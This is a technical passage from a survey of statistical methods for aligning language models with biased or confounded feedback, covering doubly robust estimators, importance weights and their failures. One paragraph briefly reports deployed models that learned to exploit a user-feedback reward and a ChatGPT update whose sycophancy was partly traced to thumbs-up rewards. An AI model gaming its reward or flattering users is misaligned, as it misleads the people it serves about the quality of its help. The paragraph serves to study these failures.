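| Source of AI labels | Agreement with original labels | Original labels only | Mixed labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
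|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every judge, including the untrained one, whose labels matched the original ones no more often than chance. Such labels should contain almost no information about preferences, and PP-SSL gained nothing from them, so ABC-Align's five-point gain over using the original labels alone needs another explanation. The AI gradients may have acted as regularization, for example, which could also explain some of the gains with better judges.

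Part of the advantage over PP-SSL also comes from how the two methods set their weights. With 5% original labels and 10% flips, the best fixed combination that allowed bias reached about 69%, and the best fixed unbiased one reached about 67%. When the methods set their own weights during training, ABC-Align reached about 68% and PP-SSL 64%. Allowing bias added about two points in this test, and PP-SSL's poorly chosen weight explains much of the remaining gap.

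The DPO experiment trained all the parameters of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the UltraFeedback dataset, again with 10% of the AI labels flipped at random. The results are the share of held-out pairs for which the trained policy's implied reward was higher for the preferred response:

| Share of original labels | Original labels only | Mixed labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
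| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

With 5% original labels, ABC-Align did as well as PP-SSL with 30%. But the comparison measured only how well a policy ranks existing responses, and a policy that ranks them better doesn't necessarily write better ones.

A final experiment did test what the model wrote, using GRPO on grade-school mathematics problems. A reliable check scored answers to a small share of the training problems, and a less accurate reward model scored the rest. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems with 5% of the training problems checked and 75.2% with 30%, between 1.5 and 2 points more than PP-SSL. The reliable signal was correctness, which doesn't vary between annotators as human preferences do. When people disagree more, AI labels predict individual human labels less well, which raises the floor $S/n$ and strengthens the case for accepting a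 good judge's small bias.

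## Ratings, upvotes and confounded feedback

Human feedback can also be biased, especially when people choose what they read and respond to. On websites and in chat applications, this feedback is often a number attached to one text, such as an Amazon rating or a Reddit upvote count. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, call such records direct outcome data. They found thousands of such datasets on Hugging Face, but fewer than 50 with paired responses.

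### Confounding and random assignment

Confounding occurs when an outside factor affects both what people read and how they rate it. In Lin and colleagues' example, people who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly.

Suppose 10% of a site's users enjoy hateful posts. Each of these users has an 80% chance of reading a given hateful post, and 90% of those who read it like it. Other users each have a 5% chance of reading it, and 10% of those who read it like it. The first group then makes up 64% of the post's readers, and 61% of all its readers like it. If every user read the post, 18% would like it. A civil post that half of all users like would look worse in the site's logs than the hateful one.

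Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. For each person, $R(y)$ is the rating they would give text $y$ if they read it, whether or not they ever do. The average over the whole population is $r^*(y) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)]$, which is 0.18 for the hateful post. The logs give only $\mathbb{E}[R \mid Y = y]$, the average among people who chose to read the text, which is 0.61 for the same post. This notation requires that a person's rating not depend on what others read, which may be false on a site that displays vote counts.

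Random assignment removes the problem because the text a person receives then says nothing about their tastes. Formally, $Y$ is independent of the full set of potential outcomes, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid Y = y] = \mathbb{E}[R(y) \mid Y = y] = r^*(y).$$

Crowdsourcing platforms often assign texts to annotators at random, so Lin and colleagues treat their datasets as randomized experiments. The resulting averages describe the annotators, who may differ from a product's users.

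Importance weights based only on the text can't replace random assignment, because they correct how often each text appears in the records but not who rated it. If the site knew which users were enthusiasts, it could divide each group's likes by that group's chance of reading the post. Among 1,000 users, the 72 likes from enthusiasts and the 4.5 expected from everyone else would then each count as 90, giving the correct 18%. But few sites record every factor that affects both reading and rating.

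### Causal preference optimization

Lin and colleagues' method, causal preference optimization (CPO), trains a policy to write texts that would earn high ratings from the whole population. Its objective is $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r^*(y)]$, which it estimates by importance sampling from $n$ randomized ratings:

$$\hat V_{\text{CPO}}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(Y_i)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(Y_i)}\,R_i.$$

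There is no separate prompt here, and $\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$ is the probability that the experiment assigns text $y$ to a reader.

Doubly robust CPO (DR-CPO) adds an outcome model $\hat r$, a reward model fitted to ratings. It applies the single-response doubly robust formula, but uses $m$ texts $\tilde Y_j$ from a fixed language model $\pi_0$ to estimate the average prediction:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(Y_i)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(Y_i)}\big[R_i - \hat r(Y_i)\big] + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{\pi(\tilde Y_j)}{\pi_0(\tilde Y_j)}\,\hat r(\tilde Y_j).$$

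A developer can generate the texts once and reuse them, but reusing them requires a second set of weights, which become more uneven as the policy moves away from $\pi_0$. Lin and colleagues knew of no earlier doubly robust method for optimizing language models. They left the extension to paired responses for later work.

Lin and colleagues state in Theorem 4.4 that, for a randomized experiment, the estimate is unbiased if either the data policy $\pi_{\text{data}}$ or the outcome model is correct. Experimenters know how they assigned the texts, so the first condition should hold by design. But if each reader receives one of 1,000 texts at random, each of those texts has a probability of 1/1,000 and every other text has a probability of zero, so a model that writes new text breaks coverage. In their experiments, they instead estimated $\pi_{\text{data}}$ with a language model fine-tuned on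 the texts. This gives new texts positive probability, but random assignment no longer guarantees correct weights.

### Learning the outcome model from confounded data

A doubly robust estimator is still consistent when the outcome model is wrong, as long as the weights are correct. A developer can therefore fit the outcome model to a large, confounded log and use a small randomized set to correct its errors.

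Suppose an outcome model fitted to the site's logs scores the hateful post 0.612 and the civil one 0.5, so that training on these scores without correction would favor the hateful post. A policy that writes the hateful post 20% of the time has a true value of 0.436, but the outcome model's estimate is 0.522. In a randomized set with equal numbers of both posts, the average residual is −0.432 for the hateful post and zero for the civil one. The hateful post has a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, so the average correction is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times (-0.432) = -0.086$, which brings the estimate back to 0.436.

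Proposition 4.5 compares the variances of the two estimators. Write $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{data}}$ for the weights on rated texts and $w_0 = \pi/\pi_0$ for those on generated texts. If the developer fits the outcome model on separate data, then

$$n\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{CPO}}) - \operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{DR}})\big] = \operatorname{Var}(w\,r^*) - \operatorname{Var}\big(w(r^*-\hat r)\big) - \frac nm\operatorname{Var}(w_0\,\hat r).$$

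Disagreement among readers of the same text adds the same amount to both variances, so it cancels. The first term on the right is the variance that comes from which texts are in the sample. The second is the part of that variance that remains after subtracting the predictions, and the third is the noise from generating only $m$ texts. DR-CPO should therefore have lower variance when $m$ is much larger than $n$ and the outcome model predicts reasonably well. As a rough guide, Lin and colleagues suggest the condition $(\hat r - r^*)^2 < (r^*)^2$. In the example, with unlimited generated texts, even the confounded outcome model reduces the variance per rating from 0.464 to 0.339.

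Lin and colleagues also suggest that DR-CPO can work without randomized data if the outcome model accounts for every confounder. This doesn't follow from their theorem, which assumes a randomized experiment. A perfect outcome model would score the hateful post 0.18, but the post's average rating in the logs is 0.612. The residuals would therefore average 0.432 instead of zero, and the correction would reintroduce the confounding. To avoid this, the developer must compute each residual from a prediction for the kind of reader who gave the rating, then average the predictions over the whole population.

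### Experiments with Llama 2

Lin and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters, using two randomized datasets. The Hate Speech dataset contains comments from Reddit and Gab that annotators marked as hateful or not. The Hong Kong dataset contains texts about the 2019–2020 democracy protests, assembled from randomly chosen passages. People read a text and then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong.

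GPT-4 compared the methods' outputs on 2,000 prompts per dataset. The table shows the first method's win rate in percent, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points.

| Comparison | Hate Speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| DR-CPO against fine-tuning on the texts only | 52.4 | 47.7 |
| DR-CPO against the outcome model alone | 56.0 | 48.2 |
| CPO against fine-tuning on the texts only | 51.7 | 52.8 |
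| CPO against the outcome model alone | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8 | 44.1 |

On Hate Speech, DR-CPO beat both baselines, but its lead over CPO was within the margin of error. On Hong Kong, CPO clearly beat DR-CPO, which did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that the data policy was easy to estimate because the texts were constructed randomly, while the ratings were hard to predict. Their outcome model for this dataset was a linear regression on word categories, which may have added more noise than it removed.

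Lin and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge 200 of the Hong Kong comparisons, about three people per comparison. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.170, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judges chose the two answers equally often, this would mean that two people agreed about 58.5% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with individual people was slightly higher, at 0.219, so the researchers consider GPT-4 a reasonable substitute for human judges. But such low agreement makes small differences between methods difficult to interpret.

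### Negated ratings as a test of confounding

To test DR-CPO with a confounded outcome model, Lin and colleagues fitted the outcome model to the Hong Kong ratings with every sign reversed, but used the original ratings for the correction. For each method, they then used 600 pairs of texts to compare a policy trained with this model to one trained with the normal outcome model.

With the outcome model alone, the normal version won 54.6% of comparisons, so negating the ratings made the policy worse. With DR-CPO, the normal version won 45.6%, so the policy improved when its outcome model was backward. The margin of error was four points for both results. Lin and colleagues do not explain the improvement.

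Lower variance can't explain it. If $\hat r$ is close to $-r^*$, the residual is about $2r^*$, and the second term of Proposition 4.5 is about four times the first. In the example with the two posts, a negated outcome model would raise the variance per rating to 0.862, compared with 0.464 for CPO.

The texts from $\pi_0$ may explain it instead. Lin and colleagues used a pretrained model for $\pi_0$ and did not fine-tune it on the Hong Kong texts. Ratings run from 0 to 100, so the normal outcome model gives nearly all of $\pi_0$'s texts a positive score, and training raises their probability even if they are mediocre. With unlimited samples, these increases would cancel out, but with a fixed sample they can shift the policy toward generic text. The negated model shifts the policy away from those texts and toward the rated ones, much as CPO does, and CPO did better on this dataset.

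Negation is a poor substitute for real confounding because it doesn't involve readers choosing what to read. It reverses the ratings of all texts, whereas confounding usually distorts some and leaves others informative. It is also easier to detect, since a prediction of −60 is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment tests whether DR-CPO can tolerate a very bad outcome model, but not whether a large confounded log is useful. Researchers could test this more closely by discarding some randomized ratings so that certain readers mostly rate certain texts, then fitting the outcome model to the rest.

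### Correcting for known confounders

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) studied a confounder in real data. On the Academia Stack Exchange, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Scores and views of questions follow a similar pattern, which suggests that the difference comes from traffic rather than answer quality. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the modified data. A model fine-tuned on the answers alone used "Happy" in 13.7% of its responses, close to the one in seven expected from the data. DPO on pairs ranked by score raised this to 21.2%.

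Loghmani also measured how well models can learn from observational data, using randomized tests of headlines from the website Upworthy. The study kept one headline from each test to imitate an ordinary log. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on this log scored 0.74 at ranking pairs of headlines, compared with 0.82 for one trained on the full experiments. The log contained only about 26% as many headline packages as the full experiments, so confounding may explain only part of the gap.

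Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates the effect of a known confounder and subtracts it from each outcome before training. In a simulation with sports headlines, the true quality was positive sentiment, but the observed score also included 0.1 times the topic's popularity. In the harder version, popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, so the observed score fell slightly as sentiment rose. Training on the observed score gave an average sentiment of 0.49, barely above the original model's 0.45. DeconfoundLM reached 0.85, close to the 0.88 from training on the true sentiment with added noise. It estimated the confounder's effect with an instrumental variable, which affects the score only by changing the confounder. Such variables can be hard to find outside a simulation.

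Le, Nguyen and colleagues modify DPO in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* to reduce bias from confounders such as topic, style and users' objectives. Comparisons remove some confounding because the same person judges both responses, so a generous rater or a busy day affects both equally. But they don't remove the bias that arises when people's tastes influence which responses they compare. If most people who compare hateful posts with civil ones enjoy hateful posts, the labels will misrepresent everyone else's preferences.

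### When users choose whether to respond

Clicks and copies add another difficulty, because a user who doesn't copy a response may still like it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a copy as evidence that the user both liked the response and was inclined to act. Its method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability of each and uses them to calculate how likely a user is to have liked a response they didn't copy.

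They simulated this feedback on three public datasets and measured how well reward models recovered the true preferences. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied response as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Importance weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
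| Stabilized doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The basic doubly robust method outperformed the simplest approach on only one dataset. It still counted uncopied responses as disliked, and reweighting can't correct those labels when they are wrong.

The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that it estimates the underlying probabilities correctly. This is hard because copy records alone aren't enough to separate how often users like a response from how often they copy one they like. For example, if users copy 20% of a certain kind of response, they might like 40% and copy half of those, or like 25% and copy 80% of those. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, addresses a related problem, which is that users tend to rate responses they feel strongly about. It combines reweighting with a loss designed for noisy feedback.

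Companies have found user feedback useful but risky to optimize. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict "Love" reactions and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Live randomized tests showed a 28% increase in Love reactions, but the policy also learned to exploit the reward. Random assignment shows that the new policy caused the increase, but it doesn't show that the policy's answers were more useful. OpenAI said that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may have contributed to the sycophancy of its April 2025 ChatGPT update.

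*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives reasons for such failures in a deployed chatbot. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common, and seldom rewarded a useful clarifying question. The share of positive ratings also varied between tasks, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the task instead of judging the answer. The developers used these signals only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

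Unmeasured confounders remain an open problem. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) recommends sensitivity analysis, which examines how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change a conclusion, and partial identification, which gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. This range can be very wide. In the earlier example, 12.5% of users read the hateful post and 61% of them liked it. With no assumptions about the other users, the share of all users who would like it could be anywhere from 8% to 95%. Showing the post to 100 randomly chosen users would give an estimate within about 7.5 percentage points of the true share.

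## Limits of the guarantee: coverage, large weights and two wrong models

Besides one correct model, double robustness requires coverage and importance weights that aren't too large. Both conditions are harder to meet when responses are long. In practice, both models are probably somewhat wrong, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Responses missing from the data

Coverage fails when the target policy gives a response that the data policy never gives. Importance weights multiply existing labels, so they cannot recover people's preferences about a response that nobody compared. For such responses, the estimate relies entirely on the preference model.

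Suppose the target policy gives a certain response 10% of the time, but the data policy never gives it. Suppose also that people would prefer this response to the reference policy's response 90% of the time. If the preference model predicts 50%, the estimate of total preference is too low by $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ at any sample size, even when the analyst knows the data policy exactly. Without relying on the preference model, the analyst can only narrow the true value to a range 0.1 wide.

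A language model gives every token some probability, so coverage fails in this strict sense mainly when the sampling software discards unlikely tokens. Near failures are harder to notice. Suppose the data policy produces a response once in 10,000 draws and the target policy produces it 10% of the time, so its weight is 1,000. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons then has an 82% chance of missing the response, in which case the estimate relies on the preference model as before. If the response appears once, with a residual of 0.5, that label moves the estimate by 0.25. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because rare large errors balance frequent small ones. The effective sample size does not reveal the problem when the response is absent, since it depends only on the weights in the records.

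The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the target policy's own responses. If half the recorded responses come from the target policy, the data policy gives each response at least half the target's probability, so no weight can exceed 2, however long the response is. But training keeps changing the policy, so comparisons collected for one version may not cover the next version's responses.

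### Weights of long responses

A response's weight is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens:

$$w(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the target policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,300. In most responses, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. The table assumes that the logarithms of the 200 ratios are independent and normally distributed.

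| Standard deviation of each log-ratio | KL divergence from the data policy | Average squared weight | Effective sample size of 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 61,000 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 7.4 | 13,500 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 2,981 | 34 |

The effective sample size falls exponentially with the divergence, so even a large dataset may contain almost no usable information about a policy that has moved far enough to write noticeably different text.

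Errors in an estimated data policy compound in the same way. If the estimate makes every token 2% too unlikely, a 200-token response gets a weight that is too large by a factor of $1.02^{200}$, or about 52. If the errors are instead independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 2%, the typical error for the whole response is only about 29%. Consistent errors, such as those from assuming the wrong sampling temperature, are much more damaging than random ones.

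### What counts as a correct data policy

Probability estimates that are accurate for each token can still be too inaccurate for a whole response. For the estimator to be efficient, the product of the preference model's error and the weights' relative error must be small compared with $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons and a typical preference-model error of 0.1, the weights' relative error would have to be well below 0.1. For a 200-token response with independent errors, each token's probability would need to be accurate to better than 0.7%.

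Knowing which model wrote the responses isn't always enough to know the data policy either, because the policy also depends on the temperature, any hidden instructions and any rule for discarding unlikely tokens. Later filtering changes it too. For instance, if the people who built a dataset removed short answers, the remaining responses no longer follow the model's distribution.

Data from several models raise a further problem, because the weights must be based on the distribution of pairs, not of single responses. Suppose one model gives A 90% of the time, another gives A 10% of the time, and every comparison has one response from each. Half of all responses are then A, so two independent draws from this mixture would differ 50% of the time, but the two responses in a recorded pair differ 82% of the time. Weights based on independent draws would therefore count the mixed pairs 64% too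 heavily. The analyst should instead divide by the probability of the whole pair, averaged over which model wrote which response. If the records show which model wrote each response, dividing by that model's own probabilities also works, though with more variance.

In the dialogue experiment in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, each AI-labeled pair had one response sampled at temperature 0.1 and one at temperature 1.0, whereas the theory assumes two independent draws from one policy.

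### Bounded weights and finite moments

Xu and colleagues assume a fixed limit on the weights, which exists whenever response length is capped and the data policy gives every response positive probability. However, the $O(\cdot)$ terms in the theorem hide the size of this limit, which the earlier calculation shows can easily be in the thousands.

For DIPO, Xia and colleagues allow unbounded weights if the average of $w^\delta$ is finite for some $\delta$ above 2. This condition suits products of token ratios better. Under the normal approximation in the table, the weights have no maximum, but every such average is finite, though it can be very large. With $\delta = 3$, it is 403 when the KL divergence is 1 and about 26 billion when the divergence is 4.

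The weaker assumption about the weights requires a stronger one about the judge. With bounded weights, the judge's error is measured by its root mean square. With $\delta = 3$, part of the bound in Xia and colleagues' Theorem 2 uses the sixth root of the average sixth power of the error, which is much more sensitive to a few large errors, so the judge has to be accurate even on rare pairs.

DB-DPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, and its bound on lost reward divides by $\varepsilon$. Because the probabilities sum to 1, $\varepsilon$ can't exceed one over the number of possible responses. Text has so many possible responses that the bound is too large to be a useful numerical limit.

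### Clipping the weights

Most implementations clip the weights, which lowers the variance but leaves part of the preference model's error uncorrected. In the running example with the wrong preference model, capping the weights at 2 reduces the multiplier on the residual for a mixed pair from $\tfrac12(3-\tfrac13)$ to $\tfrac12(2-\tfrac13)$. The average estimate falls from 0.65 to 0.6125, and the variance per comparison falls from 0.119 to 0.046.

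The squared bias is $0.0375^2$, or about 0.0014, so clipping gives the lower mean squared error when

$$0.0014+\frac{0.046}{n}<\frac{0.119}{n},$$

which holds below about 52 comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the clipped estimate's mean squared error is 12 times that of the unclipped one. The best cap therefore rises with the amount of data, from about 1.6 with 10 comparisons to 2.7 with 100 and nearly 3 with 1,000. Finding it requires knowing how wrong the preference model is, the same difficulty that arises when a method deliberately accepts some bias from AI labels.

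The next table applies the limits that DRPO and DIPO use in training to this example.

| Limits on the weights | Average estimate | Share of the direct method's bias removed | Variance per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 100% | 0.119 |
| 0.04 to 2.5 (DRPO) | 0.631 | 81% | 0.078 |
| At most 2 | 0.613 | 63% | 0.046 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 (DIPO) | 0.567 | 17% | 0.004 |

With DIPO's limits on the weights, the estimator is close to the direct method. The limits are even tighter for long text, because a 200-token response reaches a weight of 1.25 when its tokens are on average only 0.11% more likely under the target policy. Once training has changed the policy by more than that, most weights will be at the upper or lower limit and will carry little information beyond which responses the policy has made more likely.

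Xia and colleagues' theorems use unclipped weights, so they don't directly describe the models, which were trained with clipped weights. Loosening the clipping limits didn't improve those models. On summarization, DIPO's win rate according to Claude Haiku 5.5 was 70.1% with limits of 0.9 and 1.11, 69.8% with the default limits, and 68.8% with limits of 0.7 and 1.43. DIPO+ did best with the default limits, at 75.8%, versus 74.7% with the tighter limits and 74.5% with the looser ones. Most of these differences are within or close to the margins of error of about 1.2 points. But if uncorrected bias were the main problem, looser limits should have helped. The noise from larger weights may have mattered more, or the estimated ratios may have been too inaccurate for looser limits to help.

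### Pessimism and stronger penalties

A different remedy is to avoid policies that developers can't evaluate from the data. Pessimism means judging each policy by a low estimate that is still plausible given the data. Suppose one policy has an estimated total preference of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10, and another has 0.65 with a standard error of 0.02. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.50 and 0.61, so a pessimistic developer would choose the second.

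Calculating such uncertainty for every policy that a large network can represent is impractical. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, achieve a similar effect with a penalty based on the coverage coefficient,

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{X,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid X)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid X)}\right].$$

They assume that the reference policy generated the responses, so the reference and data policies are the same in their setting. The coefficient is the average squared importance weight over the data policy's responses, and it equals 1 when the target and data policies are identical. In the running example it is 2.33, which is why the effective sample size was 43% of the actual sample size. Apart from constants, the coefficient is the $\chi^2$-divergence between the target and data policies, so penalizing this divergence directly limits the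 variance of importance sampling.

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so it only weakly discourages the policy from favoring rare responses. Suppose the data policy gives a response 0.1% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons it would appear about twice, so its fitted reward depends on a couple of labels. If that reward happens to be 1 and every other response has reward 0, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the response 96% of the time. Under the penalty that Huang and colleagues propose, with the same $\beta$, it does so only 0.9% of the time.

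Huang and colleagues' method, $\chi^2$-preference optimization ($\chi$PO), changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\log z$ in the loss with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The added $z$ comes from the $\chi^2$ penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty that they keep so that DPO's derivation still works. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about $1+R/\beta$, compared with $\exp(R/\beta)$ under a KL penalty alone. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. Because $z$ can be extremely large for long text, they also clip the implied reward gap between the two responses.

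When the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy class is rich enough, they prove that the trained policy's expected reward falls short of that of any comparison policy $\pi$ by at most about

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $V$ limits the reward gaps that the policies can imply and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. This requires choosing $\beta$ to suit the comparison policy. The important feature is that only the coverage of that one policy matters. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' guarantee for DRPO requires bounded weights for every policy in the class, including ones that no developer would want. Huang and colleagues note that guarantees for DPO have the same weakness.

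Pessimism also has drawbacks. If the rare response in the example really is much better than the others, $\chi$PO will mostly miss it, and only more data can show whether it is better. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when $R = 5$. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee for general preferences when the goal is a Nash equilibrium, so part of the benefit depends on the Bradley-Terry model, which DRPO was designed to avoid.

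The penalty could still be useful in DRPO, since limiting the average squared weight would keep the correction from becoming too noisy. If a model other than the reference policy wrote the responses, the penalty should use the data policy instead, because coverage depends on which responses people compared.

### When both models are wrong

Because the bias is a product of the two models' errors, a second wrong model can make the estimate better or worse. The table combines the running example's wrong preference model, for which the direct method gives 0.55, with different assumed values for how often the data policy gives B.

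| Assumed probability of B | Doubly robust estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.550 | −0.100 |
| 0.50 | 0.588 | −0.063 |
| 0.25 (true) | 0.650 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.821 | +0.171 |

Assuming equal probabilities removes more than a third of the direct method's bias. Assuming 0.10 makes the weight of B 7.5 instead of 3, so the correction has the right sign but is far too large, and the variance per comparison rises to 0.892. Adding the preference model is still much better than using importance sampling alone, which would average 1.45 with these weights, an impossible value for a probability. But using the preference model alone would have been better still.

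Underestimating a small probability is more harmful than overestimating it, because the weights divide by the assumed probability. In this example, the doubly robust estimate beats the direct method if the assumed probability of B is between about 0.13 and 0.75. The true probability is 0.25, so an analyst who assumes twice that value still does better than the direct method, but one who assumes half of it does worse.

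*Rescuing double robustness* (2025) calls this kind of failure "double fragility". An analyst usually can't tell in advance whether it will occur. *Sufficient Covariate, Propensity Variable and Doubly Robust Estimation* (2015) notes that the result depends on how far each model is from the truth, which is hard to measure from limited data.

### Kang and Schafer's objection

The best-known criticism of doubly robust estimation concerns this case. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a study in which about half the outcomes were missing. The true average was 210, and the average among people with recorded outcomes was 200. Four variables determined both the outcomes and which of them were missing, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of these variables.

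The resulting models were wrong but looked trustworthy. In one sample, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variation and its residuals showed no obvious problem. Each wrong model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the corresponding true model. Kang and Schafer repeated the study 1,000 times at each of two sample sizes.

| Estimator | Root mean squared error, 200 people | Root mean squared error, 1,000 people | Median error, 1,000 people |
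|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression alone, wrong | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Self-normalized weighting, wrong | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust, only the outcome model wrong | 3.28 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust, only the missingness model wrong | 2.48 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

Kang and Schafer found that the doubly robust estimator worked well when one model was correct, but when both were wrong it did much worse than the regression alone, and its error grew with the sample size. Extreme samples caused only part of the problem, judging by the median error. They also tried several other doubly robust estimators, and none beat the regression when both models were wrong. They concluded that, in at least some settings, using two wrong models is no better than using one.

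### The replies

The journal published four replies. In *Comment*, the most detailed of them, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) blame the weights. In one of their 1,000 repetitions, a single person's weight should have been 38.7, but the wrong missingness model made it 17,068. The doubly robust estimate for that sample was −2,213. Leaving out this sample and one other reduced the estimator's variance from 6,854 to 890. They point out that Robins had warned about highly variable weights in earlier work, although the 2005 paper recommending routine use didn't repeat the warning. In a language model, errors of 3% per token in the same direction would make a weight wrong by a similar factor over 200 tokens.

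Robins and colleagues also argue that the simulation happened to favor regression. They kept the same population but swapped the missing and observed outcomes. With 1,000 people and both models wrong, regression had a mean squared error of 26.6, while the five doubly robust estimators they tested ranged from 8.9 to 11.5. So neither approach is reliably better when both models are wrong.

The choice of doubly robust estimator also matters. In the original simulation with 1,000 people, the standard version, which adds a weighted residual to the regression's predictions, had a mean squared error of 7,047. A version that instead uses the weights to fit the outcome regression had a mean squared error of 11.1. The regression alone still did better, at 2.9, but by far less. For preference data, this suggests giving more weight to recorded pairs that resemble the target policy's comparisons when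 fitting the preference model. Large weights then affect only how the model is fitted, and its predictions stay between 0 and 1.

In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) deny having chosen an example that favored regression and say they had expected to demonstrate the benefits of using two models. They found that the regression's predictions were biased in many places but that its positive and negative errors roughly canceled for the people with missing outcomes. They don't recommend relying on regression uncritically. They think either approach can work if analysts check it carefully, and that a simulation can make either one fail by preventing analysts from fixing visible problems.

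In their response to Kang and Schafer's paper, Anastasios Tsiatis and Marie Davidian suggested using weights only where they are moderate and relying on the outcome model elsewhere. For language models, this would mean setting the correction to zero for responses whose weights exceed some threshold. This would reduce variance more than clipping at the same threshold, but would leave more of the preference model's error uncorrected. Kang and Schafer advise against discarding people with very large weights, because those people provide the most information about people whose outcomes are missing. Similarly, the recorded responses with the largest weights are the most typical of the target policy.

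Robins and colleagues recommend checking how much the result depends on the models. An analyst could fit several preference models and data policies, then compute the doubly robust estimate for every combination. If one data policy is correct, all the estimates that use it should agree, apart from sampling error, whatever the preference model. The same holds for a correct preference model across data policies. If the estimates disagree within every set that shares a model, that would suggest that no model is right, although agreement is weak evidence when the estimates are noisy. This check takes relatively little extra work for preference data because the analyst can reuse the same labels and responses.

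Kang and Schafer's result doesn't apply directly to language models. Preference labels are 0 or 1, so a residual can't exceed 1, whereas outcomes in their simulation had a standard deviation of about 36. But the weights for text can be much more extreme, so a doubly robust estimate with a poorly estimated data policy and no limit on the weights can still be worse than a decent preference model used alone.

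### When the data policy is known

A developer who generated the responses and stored their probabilities knows the data policy exactly. Importance sampling is then unbiased, so the developer doesn't need a correct preference model for consistency.

The main benefit of the doubly robust estimator is lower variance. For missing outcomes with known probabilities, Robins and colleagues show that every unbiased estimator that ignores the order of the records has the doubly robust form for some choice of predictions. Plain weighting is the case that predicts zero for everyone, which is rarely the best choice. In their simulation with 1,000 people and a correct missingness model, the mean squared error was 26.5 for plain weighting and 3.4 with self-normalized weights. For the doubly robust estimator, it was 2.8 with a wrong outcome model and 1.4 with a correct one.

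People's preferences are harder to predict than those simulated outcomes, which limits the gain. In the earlier variation where the data policy and the reference policy gave B only 5% of the time, the doubly robust estimator would reduce the variance per comparison from importance sampling's 3.93 to 1.00 with the wrong preference model and 0.83 with the true one. Almost all the remaining variance comes from disagreement among people, which B's weight of 15 magnifies and no preference model can remove.

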